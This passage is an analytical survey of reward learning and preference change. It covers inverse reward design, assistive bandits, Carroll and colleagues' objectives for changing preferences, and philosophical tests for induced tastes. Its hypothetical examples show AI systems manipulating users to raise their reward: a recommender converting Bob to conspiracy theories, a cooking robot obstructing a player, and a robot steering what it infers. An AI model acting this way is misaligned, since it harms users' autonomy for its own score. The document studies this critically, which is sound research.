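The third factor is new and includes the example's 30%. Suppose the designer's early proxy favours discovery and her late one favours long sessions, each with the original strength of 0.731 to 0.269. In a model with a fixed goal, the two proxies cancel out and each goal gets 50%. The dated model gives a 32% chance that she changed, a 40% chance that she wanted long sessions all along, and a 28% chance that she wanted discovery all along. Contradictory proxies are fairly weak evidence of a change when each one can easily be a mistake.

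Two proxies from one designer aren't enough to tell a high conversion rate from a run of errors, so the rate has to be estimated from other data. A company with many designers could show the prototype to a random half of them before anyone writes a proxy, then compare the two groups. The company would also have to check whether the designers who changed had simply learned what long sessions are like. That would be preference discovery, which the formula doesn't distinguish from conversion.

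A brief search of arXiv found no published extension of inverse reward design to goals that the training environment can change, but it did not cover work from 2025 or 2026. The dated formula above sketches what such an extension might contain.

### When the questions do the changing

In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) replace the single proxy with a series of questions to the designer. In their example, Alice wants an assistant that buys cheap flights, and she would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts its reward function until it picks the right flight in training, a nonstop one for $7. It never wrongly picks an overnight flight in training, so she forgets to penalise them. The system then offers her two reward functions that differ on price and overnight travel. One would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an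 $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, which reveals a preference that her proxy left out.

The system chooses questions by expected information gain:

gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty about her answer if the system knew her goal

The subtraction removes questions that are unpredictable only because Alice would be unsure. In tests with simulated designers, asking as few as five questions with small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the researchers picked the options at random. Choosing options for how informative they were worked better still and often recovered the true reward function. The questions wouldn't solve the lava problem, because they can't reveal the weight of a feature missing from the training environment.

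Mindermann and colleagues give all their environments one true reward and don't consider whether a question could change it. A question might change a real designer's goal in several ways. The system asks about the trade-offs it is most uncertain about, which she may never have considered, so she may make up her mind on the spot. In some questions, she sets a few weights while the system fixes the rest, and the fixed values could anchor her choices. To answer well, she also has to look at the behaviour each option produces, and seeing it might change what she wants.

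In the constructed example, a question has likelihoods of 0.731 and 0.269. If the designer's goal is fixed, her answer gives 0.16 bits of information about it. If seeing the options converts 30% of designers with the second goal to the first before they answer, the answer gives only 0.08 bits about the goal the designer had before the question. The selection rule would still score the question at 0.16 bits, so it would choose such questions too often.

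*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an approach by He and Dragan that has the same problem. The system searches for an unusual environment in which the proxy fails, and the designer then revises the proxy. This would be very useful for finding Alice's lava, but the strange case could also change the designer's goal, and the revision would then reflect the changed goal. Repeating a few early questions at the end, and comparing designers who answered many questions with those who answered few, would give some idea of how often that happens.

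### A person who is still learning what she likes

Inverse reward design assumes that the designer knows her goal, at least implicitly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a set of options with unknown average payoffs, like a row of slot machines. In each round, the person suggests an option, the robot decides which one to use, and the person sees how rewarding it was. The robot sees only her suggestions.

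Suppose Ruth knows that ambient music gives her a payoff of 0.5. Jazz would average 0.8, but she dislikes the first jazz track she hears, so she goes back to ambient and never tries jazz again. A robot that always plays her most frequent choice will play ambient too, so neither of them will learn that jazz is better on average. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can keep choosing the worse option forever. They also prove that a robot can avoid this if Ruth suggests whatever has been best so far more often than anything else. The robot has to keep trying every option, less and less often, and otherwise play her most frequent suggestion.

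They then trained robots to help simulated people over 50 rounds with four options, each of which paid either one point or nothing. The table gives the change in the person's total from having the robot's help:

| How the simulated person chooses | Robot has the right model of her learning | Robot assumes she already knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
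| Stays after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| In proportion to each option's chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Close to the optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Ignoring the person's learning made the robot's help harmful in four of the five cases. The person who stays or switches gained the most because each of her suggestions shows the robot whether she enjoyed the last option, even though her strategy is poor when she is alone. A wrong model of learning can also do harm, and the person in the first row benefited only when the robot had exactly the right model of her. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the framework to people who avoid risk. Neither version establishes how real people learn, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their simple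 strategies stand in for actual human behaviour.

In a variant where the robot either acts or lets the person choose, the trained robot first played every option about equally often, then watched what she picked, and finally played its best guess. This helps her if her tastes are fixed, as the model assumes. If liking grows with exposure, the first phase would also make her like whatever the robot played more, and the robot would interpret the change as her learning about her tastes. A robot that can affect what it later infers may also have an incentive to steer it.

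How much weight a system should give each of a designer's draft reward functions depends on why she revised them. If the music designer was finding out what she wanted, her last proxy is the best evidence of her goal and the system should discount the first. If the prototype changed what she wanted, the first proxy is better evidence of the goal she started with, and the last is better evidence of the goal she has now.

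## Deciding which of a person's changing preferences to serve

Suppose someone with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that and order fast food. She meant both instructions, and the assistant knows when she gave each, but it can't follow both. Carroll and colleagues, who use this example in their 2024 paper, argue that standard ways of training AI systems already settle such conflicts, usually without anyone having decided how.

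### One person, several reward functions

Their model extends the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of a system that acts step by step. The ordinary version has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a single reward function. The extended version, a dynamic reward Markov decision process or DR-MDP, has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
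- Θ, the possible evaluative states of the person, which Carroll and colleagues call cognitive states
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in state θ, leads to world state s′ and leaves the person in state θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ in Θ

The transition rule T covers both the world and the person, so playing a track can change the queue and Ruth's taste. Each reward function can score any event, including events that happen while the person is in a different state. The reward function for Ruth's January tastes can score what the service plays in June, and vice versa.

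A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over the H steps being considered. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. If such a policy exists, the system can follow it without anyone deciding which preferences count.

In the paper's main example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. Under his original preferences, Bob never wants to see the theories, even while he is a conspiracy theorist. Under his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, he always wants to see them, even after he has stopped being one. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

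Bob's original preferences score the first exposure at −100. By the next step he is a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further exposure at +100. If the system scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step, constant exposure earns:

- over one step: −100
- over two steps: −100 + 100 = 0
- over three steps: −100 + 100 + 100 = 100

If doing nothing gives zero reward, the total reward from exposure is zero after two steps and positive from the third step on. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him.

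### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to combine the reward functions, including scoring each step by the person's preferences at the time. In the table, θ₀ is the person's initial state, θₜ is their state at step t, and θ_H is their final state.

| Objective | What the system maximises | What it does with Bob | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R_θₜ: each step scored by his preferences at that step | Converts him, given three or more steps | Rewards moving people to states in which they give higher scores |
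| Final reward | Sum of R_θ_H: every step scored by the preferences he ends with | Converts him, even with only one step | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
| Initial reward | Sum of R_θ₀: every step scored by the preferences he starts with | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Locks in starting preferences, and can still change the person |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step scored by the preferences he would probably have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help him improve on that path, and can still push him off it |
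| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies under which his preferences develop as they would without the system | Leaves him alone | Rules out all influence, including welcome influence |
| Myopic reward | R_θₜ for the next step only | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he is one | Makes the system less capable, and some influence pays at once |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R_θ*, where θ* is a state the designer has picked as correct | Depends on the designer's pick | Someone has to justify the pick, and serving it can still change the person |
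| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability (ParetoUD) | A policy that is at least as good as inaction under every reward function, and that no other such policy improves on | Leaves him alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Designers may be using an objective close to one on this list without knowing it. A recommender trained to maximise clicks over a long period gets each click from the user as she is at that moment, so its objective resembles real-time reward. Standard chatbot training resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because annotators judge a response after reading all of it. If each whole reply counts as a step, it resembles myopic reward. These comparisons depend on generous assumptions, such as that the system can tell a person's evaluative state from what it observes. When the assumptions fail, Carroll and colleagues expect the learned reward function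 to mix the reward functions of different people at different times, with weights that nobody chose.

A defender of real-time reward can argue that the numbers in Bob's case are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so bad for him, his original preferences would score it far below −100. Over ten steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 900 = 800, so an initial score below −900 would be enough to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues reply that Bob would then be setting his scores strategically, and that he could do the same as a conspiracy theorist. If he raised his later scores from 100 to 200, the total would be positive again even with an initial score of −1,000, and the escalation could continue without end. Adding the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same to Bob before and after the change, which philosophers and economists dispute.

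Real-time reward can also override a preference that never changes. In an example from the paper's appendix, a person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once changed, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers inaction by 5 points in both states, and doing nothing for three steps earns 15. But influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because she scores everything higher once she has changed. Someone who thinks the scores measure happiness might accept this result, since she ends up happier. Carroll and colleagues would respect the preference she holds in both states.

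### The reluctant poet

If the system scores everything by the person's initial preferences, it gains nothing by making later preferences easier to satisfy, because those don't count towards the total. It may still change the person, as Carroll and colleagues showed with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit.

In one example, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it and score each step of that life at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will get him writing and keep him at it, because only a life of poetry satisfies his original ambition. His new dislike of poetry doesn't raise the assistant's score and is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

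In a similar but admittedly less plausible example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so his assistant can get him to two only by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. This is a complete success by his original preferences, raising the score from −1 to 0, but two units score −5 by his new preferences.

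Natural-shifts reward gives the same result for Derek. Without the assistant he would have kept his ambition, so the assistant uses that ambition to score every step and pushes him into poetry. The assistant also pushes him under myopic reward, since the next step scores well by his current ambition. Under final reward, the best policy is to keep him writing until the last step and then let him stop. This is probably because stopping restores his ambition in time for the final evaluation, when he approves of years that he disliked as he lived them.

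Real-time reward leaves Derek alone but converts Bob. Apart from privileged reward, which depends on the designer's choice, only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD leave both men alone, by recommending inaction in both cases.

It is debatable whether the assistant wrongs Derek. He said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and many people keep doing demanding work knowing it may do the same to them. Carroll and colleagues label the policy undesirable, but they say that such labels are their own judgements and that readers may object. Their worry is easier to share given how long the encouragement lasts. The assistant has to keep overruling Derek's wish to stop writing, for the sake of a goal he has dropped.

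Optimizing initial reward can instead stop a person from changing. Suppose a developer trains a therapy chatbot on what a user approves of at the start, when he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot will keep encouraging those patterns, though he might otherwise have come to question them. Retraining it periodically may not help, because if the chatbot has kept the user in the same state of mind, he may give the same answers again.

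Carroll and colleagues also imagine a robot helping someone to play a cooking game. At first the player enjoys only delivering finished soups, but she comes to enjoy whatever task she does. Her taste for handling onions, θ, ranges from 0 to 1, and each onion she delivers changes it to (1 + θ) / 2, so the first one raises it from 0 to 0.5. Every soup needs three onions, so a player who likes onions has more to enjoy. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block her way to the plates until she gave in and started handling onions. A robot that maximises initial reward would keep her away from the onions, even when putting one in a pot would raise the team's score. Both robots would obstruct her in ways she never asked for, because their objectives reward it.

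### The same numbers with another story

So far, influence has mostly looked bad. To show how much this depends on the story, Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. She scores the two actions as follows:

| Diana's state | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges her |
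|---|---|---|
| Tired | +10 | −100 |
| Energised | −100 | +100 |

When Diana is energised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it then. Over three steps, constant nudging earns a real-time reward of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing earns 30, so real-time reward favours nudging Diana, as it favours converting Bob. ParetoUD forbids the nudges because, under her tired preferences, three nudges score −300 and doing nothing for three steps scores 30.

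Carroll and colleagues describe the two cases as mathematically identical. (One of their tables implies that doing nothing is worth slightly less to Bob than to Diana, but a difference that small doesn't affect the argument.) Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. An objective that depends only on the states, actions, probabilities and scores must treat both cases the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. The right answer for Diana is also open to dispute, since she may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

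One objection is that if the two cases differ morally, a complete model would include the difference, perhaps as another feature of the world or a more accurate set of scores. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description. But they reply that in practice designers won't be able to write down everything that matters or elicit it from people as scores, and that a reward-learning method could easily produce the same numbers for two situations that people judge in opposite ways.

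Bob's approval of conspiracy theories rests on false beliefs, so it might help to score each action as he would if his beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. Someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easier for some conspiracy theories than for most political questions. This approach also does little for Derek or Diana, whose reactions to poetry and exercise don't rest on any obvious factual mistake.

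Another proposal is to make θ part of the state of the world and return to a single reward function that depends on it. Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary Markov decision process can reproduce any rule for scoring whole histories, if each state includes a record of everything that has happened so far. But the designer has to choose the scoring rule before making the conversion. If she lets each step's score depend on the current θ, she has chosen real-time reward.

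The designer of a product that does one thing can choose a rule to fit that use. The maker of a fitness app might prioritise what users want when they are energised, as long as they can turn the nudges off. The designer of a social media feed can't fit a rule to a single use, because whatever the feed shows will influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and a rule that gives acceptable results for one of these may give bad results for another.

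### Parfit, Bykvist and Pettigrew

Philosophers debated how a person should choose between her own changing preferences long before anyone asked the question about machines. Parfit discussed two theories in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to the present-aim theory, what is rational for a person to do depends on her current aims, with no special weight for aims she will have later. According to the self-interest theory, she should do what will be best for her in the long run, even if it conflicts with what she wants now. Carroll and colleagues compare the present-aim theory to initial reward, possibly with the system starting again from the person's new preferences at every step. If it did, the assistant would stop pressing Derek as soon as he disliked poetry, but if his ambition then returned, it would press him to start again, and he could go back and forth indefinitely. Carroll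 and colleagues find the self-interest theory harder to translate because it doesn't specify what is best in the long run.

Parfit also considered whether someone could evaluate her life timelessly, instead of from a particular moment within it. According to Carroll and colleagues, he rejected this as a practical possibility because people make every evaluation at some point in time. An AI assistant isn't tied to any one moment of its user's life, so the timeless view is more tempting for a designer. But the assistant still needs a rule for combining what the user wants at different moments, and no such rule is neutral.

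Krister Bykvist argued in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) that a person facing such a decision should consider the people she could become and ask how each would evaluate the life they would then be living, rather than judge from a single point in time. This is sensible advice for someone wondering whether to emigrate, because it counts the views of the person who would have to live with the result. But it relies on those future views, and Carroll and colleagues question relying on them when a system may have produced them improperly. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, would be pleased with the life the recommender gave him.

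Others have doubted that there is any rational way to choose. Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) argued that a big decision changes the basis on which a person would judge it, so she has no fixed standard to use. Pettigrew offers a more constructive answer in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). In a later blog post, *Choosing for changing selves I*, he explains that he wrote the book after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child. Staying child-free might have fit his values at the time, while adopting might have fit the values he would have as a parent. He proposes that someone in this position should treat himself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values.

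A collective needs a way to reach decisions. In a project description for the University of Bristol, Pettigrew compares the task to combining the judgements of many climate scientists into one estimate of future sea level, where the most popular method is a weighted average. He applies the same method to selves. If uᵢ(o) is the value that self i gives to outcome o, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the person as a whole should value the outcome at:

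U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o)

Here is how it might work for Ruth, with invented numbers from 0 to 10. She used to love symphonies but now prefers short tracks, and she has to choose which of them the service will mostly play for the next year. She will have grown to like whichever she picks by the end of the year.

| Ruth's self | Weight | Year of symphonies | Year of short tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
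| Past | 0.2 | 9 | 3 |
| Present | 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Future | 0.3 | 8 | 8 |
| Weighted average | | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Symphonies score slightly higher. If we move a tenth of the total weight from her past self to her present one, the averages become 5.7 for symphonies and 6.3 for short tracks. Her future self doesn't affect the result because she would adapt to either kind of music. The formula doesn't specify how much weight Ruth should give to tastes she no longer has. Pettigrew acknowledges this and says that most of the book is about how to set the weights.

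Fixed weights have the same problem with Bob and Diana as the eight objectives do. Let w be the weight on Diana's energised self. At each step, a nudge is worth −100(1 − w) + 100w and doing nothing is worth 10(1 − w) − 100w. The two are equal at w = 110 / 310, or about 0.35. If w is one half, the trainer will nudge Diana, and the same weight with the same scores will make the recommender convert Bob. To treat them differently, the weights must depend on something outside the scores, such as how each self came about. A self that exists only because a recommender pushed conspiracy theories might get little weight or none. This seems right, but it requires deciding which influences are legitimate, which was the original problem.

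Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's proposal a significant step forward, but they have two other doubts about it. If a person resets the weights at every decision, even reasonable weights could lead her to make a plan and later abandon it. They also question whether weights can be separated so neatly from values. When Bob says how bad it would be to become a happy conspiracy theorist, he may already have taken into account how much that future happiness should matter, and a separate weight would then count it twice.

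In *Nudging for Changing Selves* (2022), Pettigrew turned to people who steer the choices of others, which is closer to an AI system's position. One test of a nudge is whether the nudged person judges it legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had pointed out that this test often seems to give the wrong answer when the nudge changes someone's values, since she may approve afterwards only because of the change. Carroll and colleagues report that Pettigrew's alternative requires her to think the nudge beneficial both before and after it. She judges by her weighted values, which already take her other selves into account. Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD extends this idea from a single nudge to a whole policy, and from two moments to every state the person could reach.

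### Permission only when every self agrees

The first half of ParetoUD, unambiguous desirability, compares each policy with one in which the system never acts:

expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every θ in Θ

The test compares scores only within each reward function, so 100 points need not mean the same to Bob before and after his conversion. The second half, Pareto efficiency, discards any policy that could be improved under one reward function without making it worse under any other.

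ParetoUD allows some influence. Taylor, another of the paper's characters, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer either career to the other after taking it up, but in every state considers staying undecided the worst outcome. The assistant may therefore argue for either career. ParetoUD doesn't determine which one, and Carroll and colleagues leave a better way of choosing to future work. An assistant that broke the tie arbitrarily would be choosing Taylor's career arbitrarily, so in practice it should help Taylor think the decision through instead.

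ParetoUD seems too cautious. It can rule out a policy because of a single reachable state of mind, however brief, even if the person would welcome the policy in every other state. Tutors and therapists are valuable largely because they change people, sometimes despite resistance at the time. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is often the only policy that passes, and suggest that developers should then reconsider whether to build the system at all. That suggestion is reasonable for a conspiracy recommender, but less so for Diana's trainer. They don't claim that ParetoUD is the right answer. They conclude more broadly that designers must trade off the safety of acting only when every self agrees against the risk of judging for themselves which influence is acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic that acceptable compromises exist, because people manage to help one another fairly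 well without any theory of changing selves.

Critics can also object that the examples are too simple, since each has only a handful of states and Carroll and colleagues picked the scores themselves. They reply that simple examples are enough to prove that each objective can fail, and that they chose scores a reward-learning method might plausibly produce if it asked people in each state of mind. This reply supports their claim that each objective can fail, but the examples don't show how often real-time reward would lead to something like Bob's conversion, and Carroll and colleagues call for work with real human data. They also assume that the system knows every reward function and how the person moves between them, which they argue makes the result stronger, because the choice remains hard even with perfect information.

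Their reply about inaction is less satisfying. Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD all need a definition of inaction. Carroll and colleagues admit that inaction is hard to define in practice, but maintain that the concept is still useful for theory, and advise more caution about influence where defining it is especially hard. But for the two objectives that left both Bob and Derek alone, caution means staying close to inaction, so the advice is difficult to follow when nobody can say what inaction is. In one of their examples, about a news recommender, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study social media have compared recommenders with a newest-first feed, with random posts and with having no platform at all. A recommender might pass the test of unambiguous desirability when compared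 with random posts, because it is better by every preference a user could come to have, but fail when compared with no platform, because it is worse by the preferences she had before she joined.

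## Telling induced tastes from stable values

Scores alone can't tell Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories apart from Diana's workouts, so someone has to examine the preferences themselves.

An induced taste is a preference that a person has only because of exposure to the system. A stable value is an evaluation that persists across presentations, exposures and time. A preference can be both, as it would be if the music service gave Ruth a taste for ambient music and she still loved it ten years after cancelling her subscription. Knowing that the service caused her taste wouldn't settle whether the service should act on it. Philosophers have proposed several tests for deciding this, based on how a preference arose, whether it would survive better information, whether the person wants to have it, and whether it lasts.

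### How the preference arose

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) calls this adaptive preference formation, in which people adjust what they want to what they think they can get. Elster raised it as a problem for utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. These utilitarians would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, even though he stopped wanting them only because he thought he couldn't have them. If people could adapt to anything, any arrangement would satisfy them, so their wants would give no guidance on which to choose. A music service makes the same mistake if it drops symphonies from Ruth's home screen and later cites her lack of interest as the reason.

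To apply the origin test, a judge traces how the preference formed. The preference is suspect if it formed because other options were missing, rather than because of anything about the preferred option.

Elster made an exception for someone who knows that an option is closed to her and deliberately trains herself to enjoy what remains. He thought this "character planning" was good for her autonomy, or at least not bad in the same way. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that Elster never found a clear line between character planning and adaptive preference formation. Consciousness of the process can't be the test, because hunger and sleepiness arise unconsciously and nobody thinks they threaten autonomy. Colburn draws the line at covert influence, meaning an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes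 are sour if he saw that he believed it only because they were out of reach, but a character planner can keep her preference while knowing exactly why she has it.

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman adapted the origin test by asking the person herself whether she would have resisted the process that formed her desire if she had been paying attention to it. Her answer counts only if nothing is inhibiting her self-reflection, she is minimally rational and she isn't deceiving herself. A music service could show Ruth the log of what it played and why, then ask her this question.

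The test can reject good preferences. Suppose an injured violinist takes up conducting because it is the only musical work left to her, and gradually comes to prefer it without noticing the change. She loves her new career and has no reason to give it up. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He separates good ones from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of them. Costella, in *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, suspects that the many philosophers who side with Elster have confused whether an adaptive preference is rational with whether it is good for the person who has it.

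But Bruckner's defence doesn't solve Elster's original problem. The violinist is right to enjoy conducting, but her enjoyment doesn't show that the accident did her no harm. Likewise, Ruth may be right to enjoy the music she now gets, but her enjoyment isn't evidence that the service was right to drop the symphonies.

### What survives better information

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind without anyone pressing her towards a conclusion. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise.

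A service can run a modest test for induced tastes by correcting a person's false beliefs and asking her again what she likes. If Ruth likes an album because the service falsely told her that all her friends love it, she might lose interest once she learns the truth. *Constructive Alignment* describes earlier research in which students based some of their educational preferences on inaccurate folk theories, and correcting those theories changed the preferences.

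Brandt's test gives wrong results in both directions. If a smoker's craving for cigarettes would survive any amount of picturing his own lungs, the test classifies the craving as rational. Someone who repeatedly pictures the inside of a sausage factory may go off sausages, and the test then classifies her taste for them as irrational, although she made no mistake in liking them.

The judge also has to decide which facts to present. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a theory built only from preferences can't specify what counts as "full information". That requires a judgement about what matters in a human life. This is a minor problem when the fact is whether Ruth's friends like an album, but it becomes serious when people disagree about which facts are relevant, as they do in politics.

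L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes experiences that teach a person something no description could have taught her and also change what she cares about. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and becoming a vampire. Friends who are already vampires may all recommend becoming one, but they are judging by the values they have as vampires. This points to a deeper limit in Brandt's test, which tries to hold the person fixed while adding information. That is impossible if the only way to inform her is to change her. Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

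Her argument applies to fewer cases than it might seem to. Ruth can sample six jazz tracks without becoming a different person, and her opinion of them will be better informed afterwards. But she can't use the test to find out in advance whether she would be glad to have spent ten years on the saxophone.

### What the person wants to want

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt observed that people have desires about their desires. Two addicts may have equally strong cravings, yet one wishes the craving would not move him to act and the other is happy to act on it. Such a wish is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Gerald Dworkin later defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order preferences and to accept them or try to change them. In the endorsement test, the judge asks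 which wants the person endorses, and the system serves those.

The endorsement test is the easiest to apply, and it gives a sensible answer for someone who scrolls until two in the morning and wishes she didn't. But Colburn presents a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband strongly wants not to wash the dishes, and just as strongly wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. The test would discount her reluctance because she doesn't endorse it. Friedman thought it far from clear that the woman would be more autonomous if she followed her higher-order preference, and Colburn thinks most people's intuitions favour her reluctance to wash up.

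The same weakness matters for AI systems, because a system that can shape what people want can also shape what they want to want. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, enjoys the theories and is also glad that somebody showed him what he now sees as the truth.

One response is to ask whether the person endorses the way she came to endorse the preference. But the same influence might have shaped that answer too, so there is no obvious place to stop. Another response is to use endorsements from before the exposure, but a person may have given those in ignorance, and holding her to them would prevent her from learning. Combining tests seems more promising. Christman's question is about how a preference formed, and if the wife could consider how she came to want to be obedient, without fear or pressure, she might well say that she would have resisted.

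### What lasts

In the stability test, people answer the same question presented in different ways, after different exposures, and again some time after their exposure to the system ends. Preferences that depend on continued exposure should fade.

*Constructive Alignment* cites a large withdrawal trial in which researchers randomly assigned people to deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US election. Their political polarisation fell and they reported greater well-being, so some of the polarisation had evidently depended on continued use. But they also consumed less news. Some of the change might therefore come from being less informed, in which case the information test would favour the views they held while still on Facebook.

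A preference can last without being worth keeping, as when a prejudice learned in childhood persists for seventy years in every setting. Conversely, a man who stops playing the cello for a year may find that slow movements no longer hold his attention, but this doesn't show that the cello never mattered to him.

How much stability to expect also depends on the kind of preference. *Constructive Alignment* divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that are part of someone's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. Immediate wants change with hunger and tiredness, so a judge can infer little from a new craving, whereas a change in commitments within a few months would be more surprising. Even deep commitments shift with age, as people come to put more weight on close relationships. A judge who finds a change therefore still needs a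 comparison group before blaming the system.

### Values that people have to acquire

All these tests can wrongly count against worthwhile values that someone worked to acquire. Agnes Callard discusses such cases in *Aspiration* (2018). A student who doesn't yet enjoy classical music may take a music appreciation class because she suspects she is missing something in the music. She can't fully justify the effort in advance, because she doesn't yet grasp the value that would justify it. Callard calls her reasons "proleptic", meaning they rest on an incomplete, anticipatory sense of some good.

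At the start, this student would do badly on the information test, because the facts she has don't motivate her, and on the stability test, because she would lose interest if the class were cancelled. She passes the endorsement test, since she wants to want the music. But a system that served only her current enjoyment would play her different music.

Callard's account explains how change can be rational, but it also gives companies an excuse for shaping their users' tastes. A company that wants Ruth to listen longer could claim that she will appreciate the result once she gets there. The student differs from a victim of that policy because she started the process herself and is directing it.

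Ammann builds on this idea. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, opens a series of posts with the argument that values are malleable, and she goes on to argue that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not. By legitimacy she means how the change came about, regardless of whether the new value is a good one. Her examples all end with someone loving jazz:

- Daniel suspects that he is missing something, and spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts.
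- Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to convert its members.
- Finley has no view about jazz until a recommender shows them many videos about it, and within weeks they are obsessed.

Ammann judges Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate, based on how much each person determined the process and whether they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while the cult deliberately undermined Elsa's ability to leave. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but they didn't set out to change, and the company behind the recommender had commercial reasons to keep them watching. The recommender may also have made it harder to stop.

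One could object that these cases change only how people pursue deeper, fixed values, such as a love of beauty. That may be true of Daniel, but it doesn't make the cult acceptable, so the question of legitimacy remains. Another objection is that some worthwhile changes require giving up control for a while, as when someone asks a friend to lock away her phone for a month. Ammann accepts that her criterion will sometimes forbid good changes. It would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could back out afterwards. She thinks the alternative is riskier because it relies on guesses about what an idealised version of each person would approve of.

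Her account is provisional, and she wants to try it on parenting and education, where children can't direct the process themselves. According to the workshop abstract *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, the account also requires developers to make sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones. A service that kept jazz from Daniel because he had fallen asleep at his first concert would be preventing a legitimate change.

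### Turning the tests into targets

AI companies already sell products as "value-aligned", although *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes research on value alignment for rarely trying to define values. Several proposals do address what a system should aim at when people's preferences are unreliable, and each builds on some version of these tests.

The online essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* uses the endorsement test. An AI system would start from the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and remove whatever she counts as a bias. It would look for "unendorsed factors", which are influences on her choices that she would rather not have, such as a prejudice. It would also look for standards she wants her decisions to meet but which they fail to meet, such as consistency over time. Higher-order preferences would normally take priority, but they can have exceptions.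 Most people think that adding a third dessert shouldn't change their choice between the first two. But a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy would switch to the largest if someone added an even larger one, and few people would call that a mistake.

To prevent manipulation, the system would learn from data it can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. The essay concedes that this protection is incomplete, because many meta-preferences become explicit only when someone asks about them, and the choice of questions can influence the answers. It reports no test of this approach. Data from the past year also offers little protection if an earlier version of the system influenced the person's behaviour during that time.

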